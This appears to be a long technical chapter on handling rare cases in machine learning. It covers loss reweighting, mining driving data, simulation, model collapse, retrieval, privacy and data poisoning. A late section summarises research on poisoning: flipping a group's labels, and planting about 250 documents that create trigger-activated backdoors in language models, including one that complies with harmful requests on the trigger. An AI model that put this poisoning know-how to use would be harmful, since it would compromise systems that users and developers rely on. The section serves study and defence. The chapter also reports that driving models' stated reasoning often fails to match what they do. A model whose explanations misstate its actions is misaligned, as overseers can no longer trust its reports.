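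Recall is the share of a class's cells that the model correctly identifies, and precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table gives average recall on rare classes and each loss's average rank by F1 over all nine pairings of model and data set.

| Loss | Multiple sclerosis | Zheng68K (blood cells) | Pancreas | Average rank |
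|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.596 | 0.610 | 0.710 | 4.56 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.687 | 0.634 | 0.772 | 2.78 |
| Class-balanced | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.746 | 2.44 |
| Focal | 0.605 | 0.625 | 0.704 | 3.44 |
| LDAM | 0.644 | 0.625 | 0.767 | 2.56 |
| Logit-adjusted | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.766 | 5.22 |

Logit adjustment ranked last, although it does well on images. This is probably because image benchmarks usually test on equal numbers of every class, while these test sets contained far more cells of some types than others.

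Suppose a classifier finds 90% of a rare cell type and mistakes 5% of other cells for it. With 100 cells of each kind, it makes 90 correct identifications and 5 false ones, so its precision is 95%. With 100 rare cells in a sample of 10,000, it still makes 90 correct identifications but 495 false ones, and its precision falls to 15%. Of the six losses, logit adjustment had the lowest precision on rare classes. Class-balanced loss and LDAM improved both precision and recall over ordinary cross-entropy.

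For some classes, the result depended on the loss and the seed. With ordinary cross-entropy, one model identified microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain, with an F1 between 0.73 and 0.84, while the other two models scored zero with every seed. Class-balanced loss and inverse-frequency weights raised one of those two models to between 0.84 and 0.87. The other model reached at least 0.86 with two seeds but no more than 0.39 with the third. A team that trained only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about either loss.

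Four rare classes did badly under every loss, with an average F1 below 0.2 even under the best loss. Two of them, both in the multiple sclerosis data, had only three training cells each, and two simpler methods that didn't use the pretrained models scored zero on both. One of these two classes was phagocytes, which had taken up material from other brain cells and so resembled them in gene activity. All three models mistook most of the phagocytes for the same two other cell types.

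Dong and Zhong then trained a simple probe on the models' internal features, and it identified both classes better than the models had with any of the six losses. They conclude that the losses leave usable information unused. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because they trained the probe on part of the test set, which had 34 cells of one class and 82 of the other, so the probe had many more than three examples to learn from. The result shows that the features can distinguish these cells, but not that a model with a better loss could learn to do so from three examples.

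Among the other 19 rare classes, those with the fewest training cells gained the most from changing the loss (r = −0.77). Part of this could be chance, because Dong and Zhong used each class's best result from the six losses. That choice inflates the gains of classes with noisier scores, which tend to be the small ones.

### Matching the method to the cause

The right remedy depends on the cause the team has diagnosed, and the cost on common inputs varies too.

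| Diagnosed cause | What to try | Cost on common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are accurate, but the classifier seldom chooses the rare class | A cost-based threshold if the costs are known, otherwise logit adjustment | More false alarms; on ImageNet-LT, about 9 points of accuracy on frequent classes for 12 on rare ones |
| The features distinguish the rare classes, but the last layer doesn't | Retrain the last layer on balanced samples | Usually some head accuracy, plus distorted probabilities |
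| The optimiser is slow on rare classes | Class weights or a different optimiser | Often small, but strong weights can make training unstable |
| The model is too small, or common inputs undo what it learned | Moderate oversampling, or a larger model | Oversampling pushes out some features for common inputs; a larger model costs more to run |
| A shortcut fails for a known group | Group-robust optimisation, or last-layer retraining balanced by group | Higher loss on the majority group |
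| There are few examples, but a pretrained model covers similar inputs | Light fine-tuning with a logit-adjusted loss | Up to about 3 points on head classes, compared with full fine-tuning |
| There are only a handful of examples, and every loss fails | More data, or a classifier that declines to answer | The cost of collecting data, or of having people handle the declined cases |

When the probabilities are sound, changing the threshold is the best first step because it needs no retraining and is easy to reverse. The team should choose the threshold, or the value of τ, using examples kept out of both training and the final test. These examples need to include enough rare cases.

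## Supplying examples and knowledge the training set lacks

When a training set has only three examples of a rare case, reweighting them doesn't add new ones. Waiting for more to occur naturally can be slow. A self-driving fleet has to drive about a billion miles to collect 1,000 examples of a scenario that occurs once in a million miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company had driven just over 200 million miles by August 2026, enough for about 200 examples of that scenario, or about 20 of one ten times rarer.

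Engineers who can't wait for rare examples to turn up have to search larger archives, make artificial examples, or let the system look up or work out what it never learned.

### Mining recorded data

Private cars drive far more miles than robotaxis. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove 25 miles a day, they would cover a billion miles in five days. Mobileye doesn't say how much of this driving it keeps as video, but it says the archive it searches is millions of hours long. A million hours at 30 miles an hour is 30 million miles, which would contain about 30 examples of the one-in-a-million scenario.

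Searching recorded data for rare cases, called rare-example mining, usually takes several stages. Suppose a team cuts a billion miles of driving into ten billion clips, of which 1,000 show the scenario it wants. A fast filter that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other clips returns 900 correct clips and a million wrong ones. If a slower model then keeps 90% of the correct clips and one in 1,000 of the wrong ones, people have about 810 correct clips and 1,000 wrong ones to check. Waymo also searched in stages to find clips for its WOD-E2E dataset.

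A filter that takes little compute can look for events such as hard braking, for objects with a high rareness score, or for text that matches a description. Waymo runs an automated "critic" that looks for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week. A filter that relies on events will miss a hazard the car never reacted to. For example, if the car failed to detect someone at the kerb and the person stayed there, the log looks like an ordinary drive.

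Mining can work well when the target is clear. Jiang and colleagues, for example, improved the detection of large vehicles by having people label the rarest-looking objects. But adding mined clips makes rare cases more common in the training data than they are in reality, which distorts a model's probabilities just as oversampling does.

### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's method for choosing what to mine is called scenario boosting. It adapts boosting, an older technique in which each round of training concentrates on the examples that the previous round got wrong. In its extreme form, boosting minimises the largest loss on any single example, so one wrong label can take over the training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise this instead:

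max over scenarios s of (average loss over variations of s)

Suppose scenario A has 100 variations. The loss is 0.1 on 99 of them and 10 on the other, which is mislabeled, so the average loss is about 0.2. Scenario B has a loss of 2 on every variation. Ordinary boosting would concentrate on the mislabeled variation in A, while scenario boosting would choose B because its average loss is higher.

A software agent called Meteor searches for the worst scenarios. It uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and works in rounds:

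1. Before the first round, the model writes a description of about 120 words for every clip in the archive and scores properties such as rarity and visibility. The archive also stores embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar scenes.
2. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, a detector seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
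3. It searches the archive with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. It runs the detector on the results. If the loss is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the failure as reproducible.
5. Training continues with these clips, plus generated ones if the archive has too few, and the process repeats from step 2.

The objective resembles group-robust optimisation, but nobody has to label the groups in advance, and the search can reach beyond the original training set.

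The check in step 4 is weak because a distant pedestrian in fog also causes an above-average loss every time, and more training may not help. A fairer comparison would use pedestrians at the same distance with their legs visible. Testing many hypotheses also produces false alarms. If Meteor tested 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name. Feldman points out that a subpopulation need not match any nameable category, which suggests that the search will miss some recurring failures. The objective also ignores frequency and harm, so the scenario with the highest loss gets priority even if it does little damage. A team could fix this by multiplying each scenario's loss by its expected harm.

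Neither account of Meteor gives error rates before and after its use, and both come from Mobileye, which built it. A useful test would set aside some clips of each scenario before training, then use them to compare Meteor with a simpler mining method that adds the same number of clips to the training set.

### Simulation that replays and simulation that reacts

A simulator can stage a scenario as often as engineers like. In the simplest kind, the policy controls one car in a replay of a recorded drive, and everyone else repeats their recorded movements. If the policy merges in front of a car whose real driver would have slowed down, the replayed car keeps its speed and hits the policy's car. A policy that learned by trial and error from such replays might never merge in heavy traffic.

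In a reactive simulation, the other road users respond to what the self-driving car does. Waymo considers this essential for training on events such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a motorway, because the outcome depends on what each driver does next.

A simulator can be called "closed-loop" even if the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. In Nvidia's AlpaSim, the policy's actions move the car and change its camera view, but the other traffic follows its recorded paths. AlpaSim rebuilds scenes from real drives, and the images deteriorate when the car goes somewhere the original car didn't. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia therefore excluded any collision or similar event that occurred more than 4 metres from the recorded path. That makes it hard to test a large swerve around a fallen rider.

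A world model avoids this limit by generating what the sensors would record next, given the car's actions. Waymo (2026) describes one in *The Waymo World Model*. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, to produce both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
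- They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data that a Waymo car would have recorded on the same drive. So the model's knowledge of rare scenes comes mostly from videos that Waymo's fleet never recorded.

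### Whether simulated practice transfers to the road

Waymo's announcement doesn't report how far practice in the world model improves driving on real roads. Nor can this be inferred from the company's overall safety record, which also reflects the sensors, the maps and millions of miles of real driving. *Alpamayo-R1* claims its road tests confirm that improvements in simulation transfer to real driving. It describes a test car that drove through city streets without human intervention, but gives no mileage and no comparison with a car running the older model.

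For training in simulation to transfer to the real world, simulated animals need to move realistically as well as look realistic. If a simulated elephant looks right but always stops when a car approaches, a policy that learns by trial and error may exploit the mistake and learn to keep going.

A team can't directly check the transfer from simulation to real driving for an event that no car has recorded, but it can check it for slightly more common events. For example, it could set aside all its real recordings of fallen cyclists, train one policy with simulated fallen cyclists and another without them, and test both on the real recordings. This would test only whether each policy recognises the hazard and starts to respond well, because a recording can't show how the scene would have unfolded after a different response.

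### Generated training examples

Engineers can also generate individual examples to add to a training set. Mobileye's Genario tool takes a failure that Meteor has found and creates artificial versions with different obstacles, road layouts, weather and lighting. Mobileye presents these as a supplement to real data and does not report a measured gain from them.

Generated examples are most likely to help when the generator has learned from much broader data than the system being trained, because they then add outside knowledge, much as CLIP's pretraining did for the rare classes of ImageNet-LT. A generator that has only the hospital's three scans of a tumour can vary the contrast and position, but it has no information about the tumour's other forms. A team can measure the benefit by testing on real rare cases and comparing a system trained with generated examples to one trained with repeated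 copies of the real examples.

### How repeated training erases the tail

When models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, they lose the tail of the data distribution first. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this effect, known as model collapse.

Random sampling alone can eliminate rare inputs when models train on other models' output. Suppose a real data set is expected to contain three examples of a rare kind of input. A model trains on it and reproduces its frequencies perfectly, the model's output becomes the data set for the next model, and so on. The first data set has a 5% chance of containing no examples of that kind, and once one data set lacks it, every later one does too. The chance that it is missing rises to 15% in the second data set and about 60% in the tenth. A kind with 100 expected examples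 would almost certainly still be present in the tenth.

If half of each new data set is fresh real data, the rare kind of example can return after it has vanished, and its chance of being absent stays at about 7% instead of rising. Real models lose rare kinds more often than this calculation suggests, because they learn them less well than common ones and so tend to generate too few of them.

### When real data prevents the loss

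Researchers disagree about how much protection real data gives. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which a small share of generated data does significant damage in some settings, while mixing real and generated data avoids collapse completely in others. The paper itself studies models that create images by removing noise step by step, with fresh real data in every round of training. It shows that one small error, stopping the noise removal early, makes the models drift further from the real data with each round.

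*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises a similar dispute about keeping all the old data and adding to it. Some researchers found that errors then level off, while others argue that this only delays collapse. The guarantees of stability hold only if the first model is accurate and each round includes a high share of real data. The first model may not be accurate enough on a rare kind of input, even when it is good on average.

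Some of the alarming results also come from conditions that a careful team would avoid. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) cites research in which image generators lost the tails of their distributions after 5 to 10 rounds of training on only generated data. Its own experiments, which train language models for one to three rounds on at most 50% generated data, are closer to ordinary practice.

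Even when every round of training includes real data, a rare group can deteriorate without its count falling. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators on a mix of fresh real pictures of clothing and earlier output with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the "bag" category while scattering the typical bags, so counting pictures by class did not reveal the loss.

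How the noise was distributed among the generated examples also mattered. In a simpler test, 5% of the real data belonged to a rare group, and each round used 40 real and 88 generated examples. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds, the most typical part of the rare group had fallen below half its proper share. About 26% of runs failed when every generated example received moderate noise. About 52% failed when a quarter of the generated examples received twice as much noise and the rest received none, although the average noise variance and the amount of real data were the same.

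These data sets are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about large models. But the experiments show that a team can't judge the danger from the share of real data alone. The team should keep its real rare examples in every round and check whether typical cases survive.

Changing the loss may also help. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-generated. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much generated data before they began to collapse. The method could protect rare material, which models seldom predict confidently, but the 2.3 figure measures collapse in general, not accuracy on rare kinds of input.

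### Looking up rare facts

A language model can also use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to its input. Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model usually needs many training documents about a fact to store it in its parameters. With retrieval, the model needs one good document in the collection and the ability to find and read it. It can learn that ability from common facts, so a rare fact may need no training examples.

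Whether retrieval helps depends on how good the model's memory is. In an invented example, the search finds the right passage 70% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time. When the search returns a misleading passage, the model is right only 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

If the model is 15% accurate on rare subjects and 80% accurate on popular ones when it relies on memory alone, retrieval raises its accuracy on the rare subjects by 51 points and lowers it on the popular ones by 14.

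Kandpal and colleagues reported that, in experiments, retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents were in the training data. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped most on less popular subjects, where small models with retrieval could beat much larger ones without it. On popular subjects, bad passages sometimes led the model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have got right. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed retrieving passages only for subjects below a certain popularity. The best cut-off for a current model is probably different.

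Retrieval fails when the collection lacks the fact, unless the model detects the gap and declines to answer. It also fails when the source is wrong. Such errors are harder to catch for a rare fact, which may have only one source, than for a popular fact, where other sources can expose the mistake.

Retrieval is better at supplying facts than skills. A description of a fallen motorcyclist won't help a detector that can't pick one out in a camera image.

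### Driving models that reason in words

Some driving models, such as Alpamayo 1.5, reason in words. Developers hope these models can use general knowledge from text and pictures in situations where there is too little driving data, such as when a police officer is directing traffic after a crash.

In *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia trained three versions of a driving model with half a billion parameters on the same clips but with different labels. One version learned only the path the driver took. Another also learned a short label for the manoeuvre, and the third learned a written explanation linking the decision to its causes. The table gives the average distance in metres between the driver's actual path over six seconds and the closest of the model's six proposed paths.

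| What the model learned | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Manoeuvre and path | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Written reasoning and path | 0.794 | 0.868 |

Written reasoning reduced the error by about 5% on ordinary scenes and 13% on challenging ones.

The simulated driving results are less certain. In 75 difficult scenarios with replayed traffic, the car left the road in 17% (±3) without reasoning and 11% (±2) with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2), which could easily be chance. The car averaged 0.86 km between events for which it was to blame without reasoning, and 0.87 km with it.

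The comparison also does not show what caused the gain. Training on explanations may have taught the model to pay attention to the right things, and it might then drive just as well without writing out its reasoning on the road. Testing this requires removing the reasoning from a trained model and checking whether it drives as well.

### Removing or changing the reasoning

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) did this on a new collection of 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. Their score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, and a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction gets at most 4. The first three models below don't reason in words.

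| Model | Normal score | Score with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Most of the reasoning models scored higher than the others, but none became much worse without its reasoning, and three improved slightly. The higher scores could therefore come from the models' training data, size or pretraining. When Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the planned paths got only moderately worse.

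Changing the content of the reasoning also has a limited effect. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". This moved the model's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The resulting paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent movement.

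A driving model's written reasoning can match its path without causing it. AutoVLA went in its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes in one data set, yet editing its stated decision changed its path only slightly. The words and the path probably match because both come from the same images. Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Even so, an engineer can't rely on this model's explanation to predict where the car will go.

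### Making the reasoning count

Driving models sometimes describe better actions in their reasoning than they carry out. Wagner and colleagues extracted the actions each model had described and fed them into a simple model of the car's motion. Eight of the ten driving models scored higher this way. The other two were the Alpamayo models, which had driven best in the test, and their scores fell by almost 0.4.

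Training can also reward a model for doing what it says it will do. In *Alpamayo-R1*, rewarding good explanations alone raised their quality from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered their agreement with the planned path from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. Yet Wagner and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, which also had reinforcement learning after its initial training, carried out all of its stated actions in only 16% of their unusual scenes. Their test is stricter than Nvidia's. Nvidia also measured agreement with the same kind of rule it had used as a reward, so the 0.85 may overstate how well the behaviour carries over to rare scenes.

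*SteerVLA* (2026) reports a larger advantage from a system that turns explicit reasoning into detailed driving instructions. In simulation, it scored 4.77 points higher than SimLingo, an earlier driving model, across a standard set of routes, and 8.04 points higher on the unusual ones. But comparing two different systems doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A better test would run the same trained model through many rare scenarios in a reactive simulator, both with and without its reasoning. It should also account for the time the reasoning takes. In Nvidia's measurements, writing the explanation added 70 milliseconds to a 29-millisecond planning step. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 2 metres in that extra time.

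## Privacy and poisoning risks in the rare part of the data

When a system learns a rare case from one or two examples, those examples can greatly change its behaviour. This makes it more accurate on rare cases, but it also creates security risks. Someone who can query the system may be able to find out whether a particular record was in its training set. It may also be possible to control how the system treats a whole kind of input by planting a few false records.

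The classifier in the earlier example labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the photograph was in the training set, and then sees the classifier label it correctly. The odds that it was in the set are now 0.95 to 0.15, or more than six to one. The same test on a typical photograph would barely change the odds, because its memorisation value is near zero. If the records are scans of people with a rare disease, knowing that someone's scan was in the set reveals their diagnosis. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that privacy risk differs between groups, and that the differences shrink as protection gets stronger.

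### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is an allowance for failure, such as one in a million. The limit applies to every possible record, including the most unusual ones.

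In the photograph example, let S be all the classifiers that label the photograph correctly. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the chance of a correct label after training on the photograph is at most e × 0.15, or about 41%. Its memorisation value then can't exceed 0.26, compared with 0.80 in ordinary training. Strong privacy therefore prevents much of the singleton fitting that Feldman's theorem requires. When ε is 6, e^ε is about 400, so the formula allows almost complete memorisation. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and private training can keep memorisation far below it.

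The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length (clipping), then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

### The cost to small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that rare groups lose the most accuracy under differentially private training. In one experiment, they cut the number of handwritten 8s in a training set from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. Private training with an ε of 6.23 lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on the 2s and from 97% to 77% on the 8s. With gradient clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

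This is partly because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Clipping limited each image's gradient to a length of 1, so the 8s could together move the model by at most 2 or 3 units in any direction, while the noise in that direction was typically 0.8. A common digit had about 28 images per batch, so the noise mattered much less. Clipping also shortened the gradients of the 8s more. Their lengths were 110 to 170 during private training, so clipping kept less than 1% of the length. The gradients of common digits had lengths of 11 to 23, and clipping kept 4% to 9%.

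Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee, and longer training didn't close the gap. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model could not learn the class at all while ε stayed below 10.

Privacy also conflicts with some remedies for rare classes. Oversampling might use one rare record 50 times, and clipping each copy's gradient doesn't limit the record's total influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore say that engineers can't directly combine DP-SGD with oversampling or extra weight on rare examples.

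*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses across groups to differences in the strength of their features and in how much clipping affects them, as well as to group size. In a collection of nature photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were a fairly small class.

Differentially private training can also reduce accuracy more on unusual examples within a class. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same on typical and atypical images without privacy, but significantly lower on the atypical ones with an ε of 8. Their theory is consistent with this result, but it compares upper bounds on the two error rates, so it doesn't prove that either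 rate is higher.

### Newer measurements of the accuracy gap

A 2023 study suggested that the unequal loss mostly disappears if engineers tune settings such as the learning rate for private training instead of reusing those from ordinary training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six data sets with an ε of 5. Without separate tuning, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Tuning narrowed the gap on three data sets, and on one of these it eliminated the effect of private training. It didn't help on the face photographs or the handwritten digits.

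A statistically significant difference can still be small. On the income prediction task, the accuracy gap between men and women was 11.3 percentage points with ordinary training, 12.0 with private training and 11.8 after tuning. Each comparison used five runs per model, and Demelius and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so chance may explain some of the results. Tuning can also weaken privacy, because the choice of settings can leak information about the data.

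Pretraining may help more. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that models pretrained on ordinary pictures and then privately fine-tuned were almost as accurate as non-private models, and that the differences in AUC between subgroups were not systematically larger. This fits the earlier evidence that pretrained models need fewer examples of a rare class. But the results varied more for small subgroups, so an average near zero doesn't rule out worse performance for a particular one. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the pictures used in pretraining.

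### Whether image generators have to memorise

Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, can reproduce their training images. They are trained to recover original images from versions with different amounts of added noise. A model that did this perfectly for a finite training set would generate only copies of the images in that set, so any new images come from imperfect fitting.

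*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) applies Feldman's argument to each noise level separately. When there is little noise, a rare breed of dog still looks different from other breeds, so the data remain heavy-tailed and fitting a single example is worthwhile. With enough noise, the breeds merge into one common kind, and the benefit of memorising a single example shrinks. Memorisation is therefore necessary only at low noise levels, where the model fills in fine detail, and not at the high noise levels that determine the image's overall structure.

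The training method makes one noisy copy of each training image. The model learns from these copies at high noise levels and from the originals at low ones. The table gives results for photographs of faces. FID measures how much the generated images differ overall from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training images | Copies, ordinary training | Copies, new method | FID, ordinary training | FID, new method |
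|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |

So a model can copy much less without producing worse images, at least when the training set is small. With 3,000 training images, there was little copying even without the method. The method by itself did little to reduce copying in a text-to-image model, because certain prompts trigger copying regardless of the starting noise.

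Shah and colleagues offer no privacy guarantee. They report average copying rates, so a person with an unusual face could remain exposed even if the average fell.

### Poisoning a small group

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change how a model behaves. Subpopulation poisoning lowers accuracy on one group while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly intact. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 such experiments to test whether larger models are more vulnerable.

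They expected this because larger models can treat each group more separately. If a model predicts each group's most common label, reversing just over half of a group's labels will reverse the predictions for the whole group. A small model is less able to draw a separate boundary around one group, so correctly labelled examples from neighbouring groups help hold the boundary in place.

The team used three data sets, covering incomes, online comments and celebrity photographs. They defined groups by features such as ethnicity, topic or hair colour, reversed some of one group's labels, and measured how far accuracy fell on new examples from that group. The table shows how much larger this fall was, in relative terms, for the largest model than for the smallest.

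| Data set | One wrong label per correct one | Two wrong labels per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 82% | 89% |
| Comments | 27% | 45% |
| Photographs | 0% | 22% |

Larger models start with higher accuracy, but that can't fully explain why they lose more of it. After the stronger attack on the comments, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. One group had 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. Reversing about 209 of their labels lowered accuracy on the group by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. For the largest groups, accuracy fell by about the same amount in all the models.

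The attacks barely harmed the smallest groups, which lost an average of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such attacks on small groups seem infeasible because the models don't extend the wrong labels to the rest of the group. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of reversed labels was proportional to the group's size, so the smallest groups also had the fewest wrong labels. An attacker who can add new records, rather than only change existing ones, isn't limited by the group's size.

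### A near-constant number of planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can add documents to a language model's training text. The planted documents create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In effect, the attacker invents a rare kind of input and supplies all the examples of it.

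The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text. With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the text.

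This result is also evidence against Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that common inputs drown out rare ones. Their formula implies that the number of rare examples a network needs grows with the square root of the size of the training set. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, so it should have needed about 4.7 times as many planted documents. If 100 were too few for the smallest model, the largest should have needed more than 470, but 250 were enough. The evidence is not decisive, because the larger model's extra width would lower the number it needs.

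Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when they came with a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

These were simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more documents. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training text would survive the safety training that companies give models before release.

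### Why ordinary tests miss the change

Damage from poisoning is hard to see in average accuracy when it affects only a rare group, as are other failures on rare groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of a classifier's inputs and poisoning lowers accuracy on that group from 90% to 10%, average accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points.

Testing by group can reveal a fall this large, even with only ten items from the affected group.

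A backdoor is harder to find because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned scored about the same on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models. Testing by group wouldn't have helped unless the testers had guessed the trigger.

### Defences and what they cost

Removing unusual examples before training can catch planted documents, but it also removes genuine rare examples, because they are unusual too. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents includes 250 planted ones and 100,000 genuine ones of rare kinds. A filter that removes the most unusual 1% takes out 100,000 documents, of which 200 are planted and 99,800 are genuine. If 60,000 of those genuine documents are of rare kinds, the team has lost 60% of its rare examples to remove 200 planted documents.

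A rareness score alone isn't enough to distinguish a valuable example from an attack, just as Jiang and colleagues couldn't separate rare vehicles from labelling mistakes with such a score. People could review the flagged documents instead of deleting them all, but at one minute each, 100,000 documents would take almost 1,700 hours. A skilled attacker might also write documents that look ordinary. Gupta and colleagues say data cleaning is often inadequate when the alterations are subtle.

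Differential privacy limits the effect of one planted record, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows. If δ is zero, k planted records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε). When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7 for one record and 20 for three, and for 250 it is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. The genuine rare groups would still bear the loss of accuracy that differential privacy causes.

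Checking each document's source can remove planted documents without removing genuine ones just for being unusual. A hospital may be able to trace a scan to a particular machine and patient, but text collected from the web often has no reliable record of who wrote or changed it. A rule that accepts only well-known sources would also exclude many small websites, which may be the only sources for a rare language or subject. Privacy measures can make the checks harder still, because some contributors encrypt the data they supply.

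Testing by group leaves the training data untouched, but testers need to know which group each item belongs to. Records may lack this information, or the law may restrict its use when it concerns ethnicity or health. A team that can't label its whole collection can still assemble a small test set of rare cases from sources it has verified, and test every new version of the model on it. This would catch a large drop in performance on those groups, but not on groups nobody thought to include.

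## Estimating the rate of rare failures before deployment

A system that passes every test can still fail in use, because a team may not be able to run enough tests to encounter a rare failure. To decide whether the system is safe enough, the team needs an upper limit on its failure rate. Ordinary testing can give this limit with few assumptions, but it takes an impractical number of tests when failures are very rare. Some methods need fewer tests because they assume more about how failures arise.

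### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This is the same formula as for the chance that a data set lacks a rare kind, and it falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that happens, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test trials without a failure, the rule of three gives about 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would reveal a failure. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system before the test. The trials must also be independent draws from the inputs the system will receive in use, and frames from the same drive are not independent.

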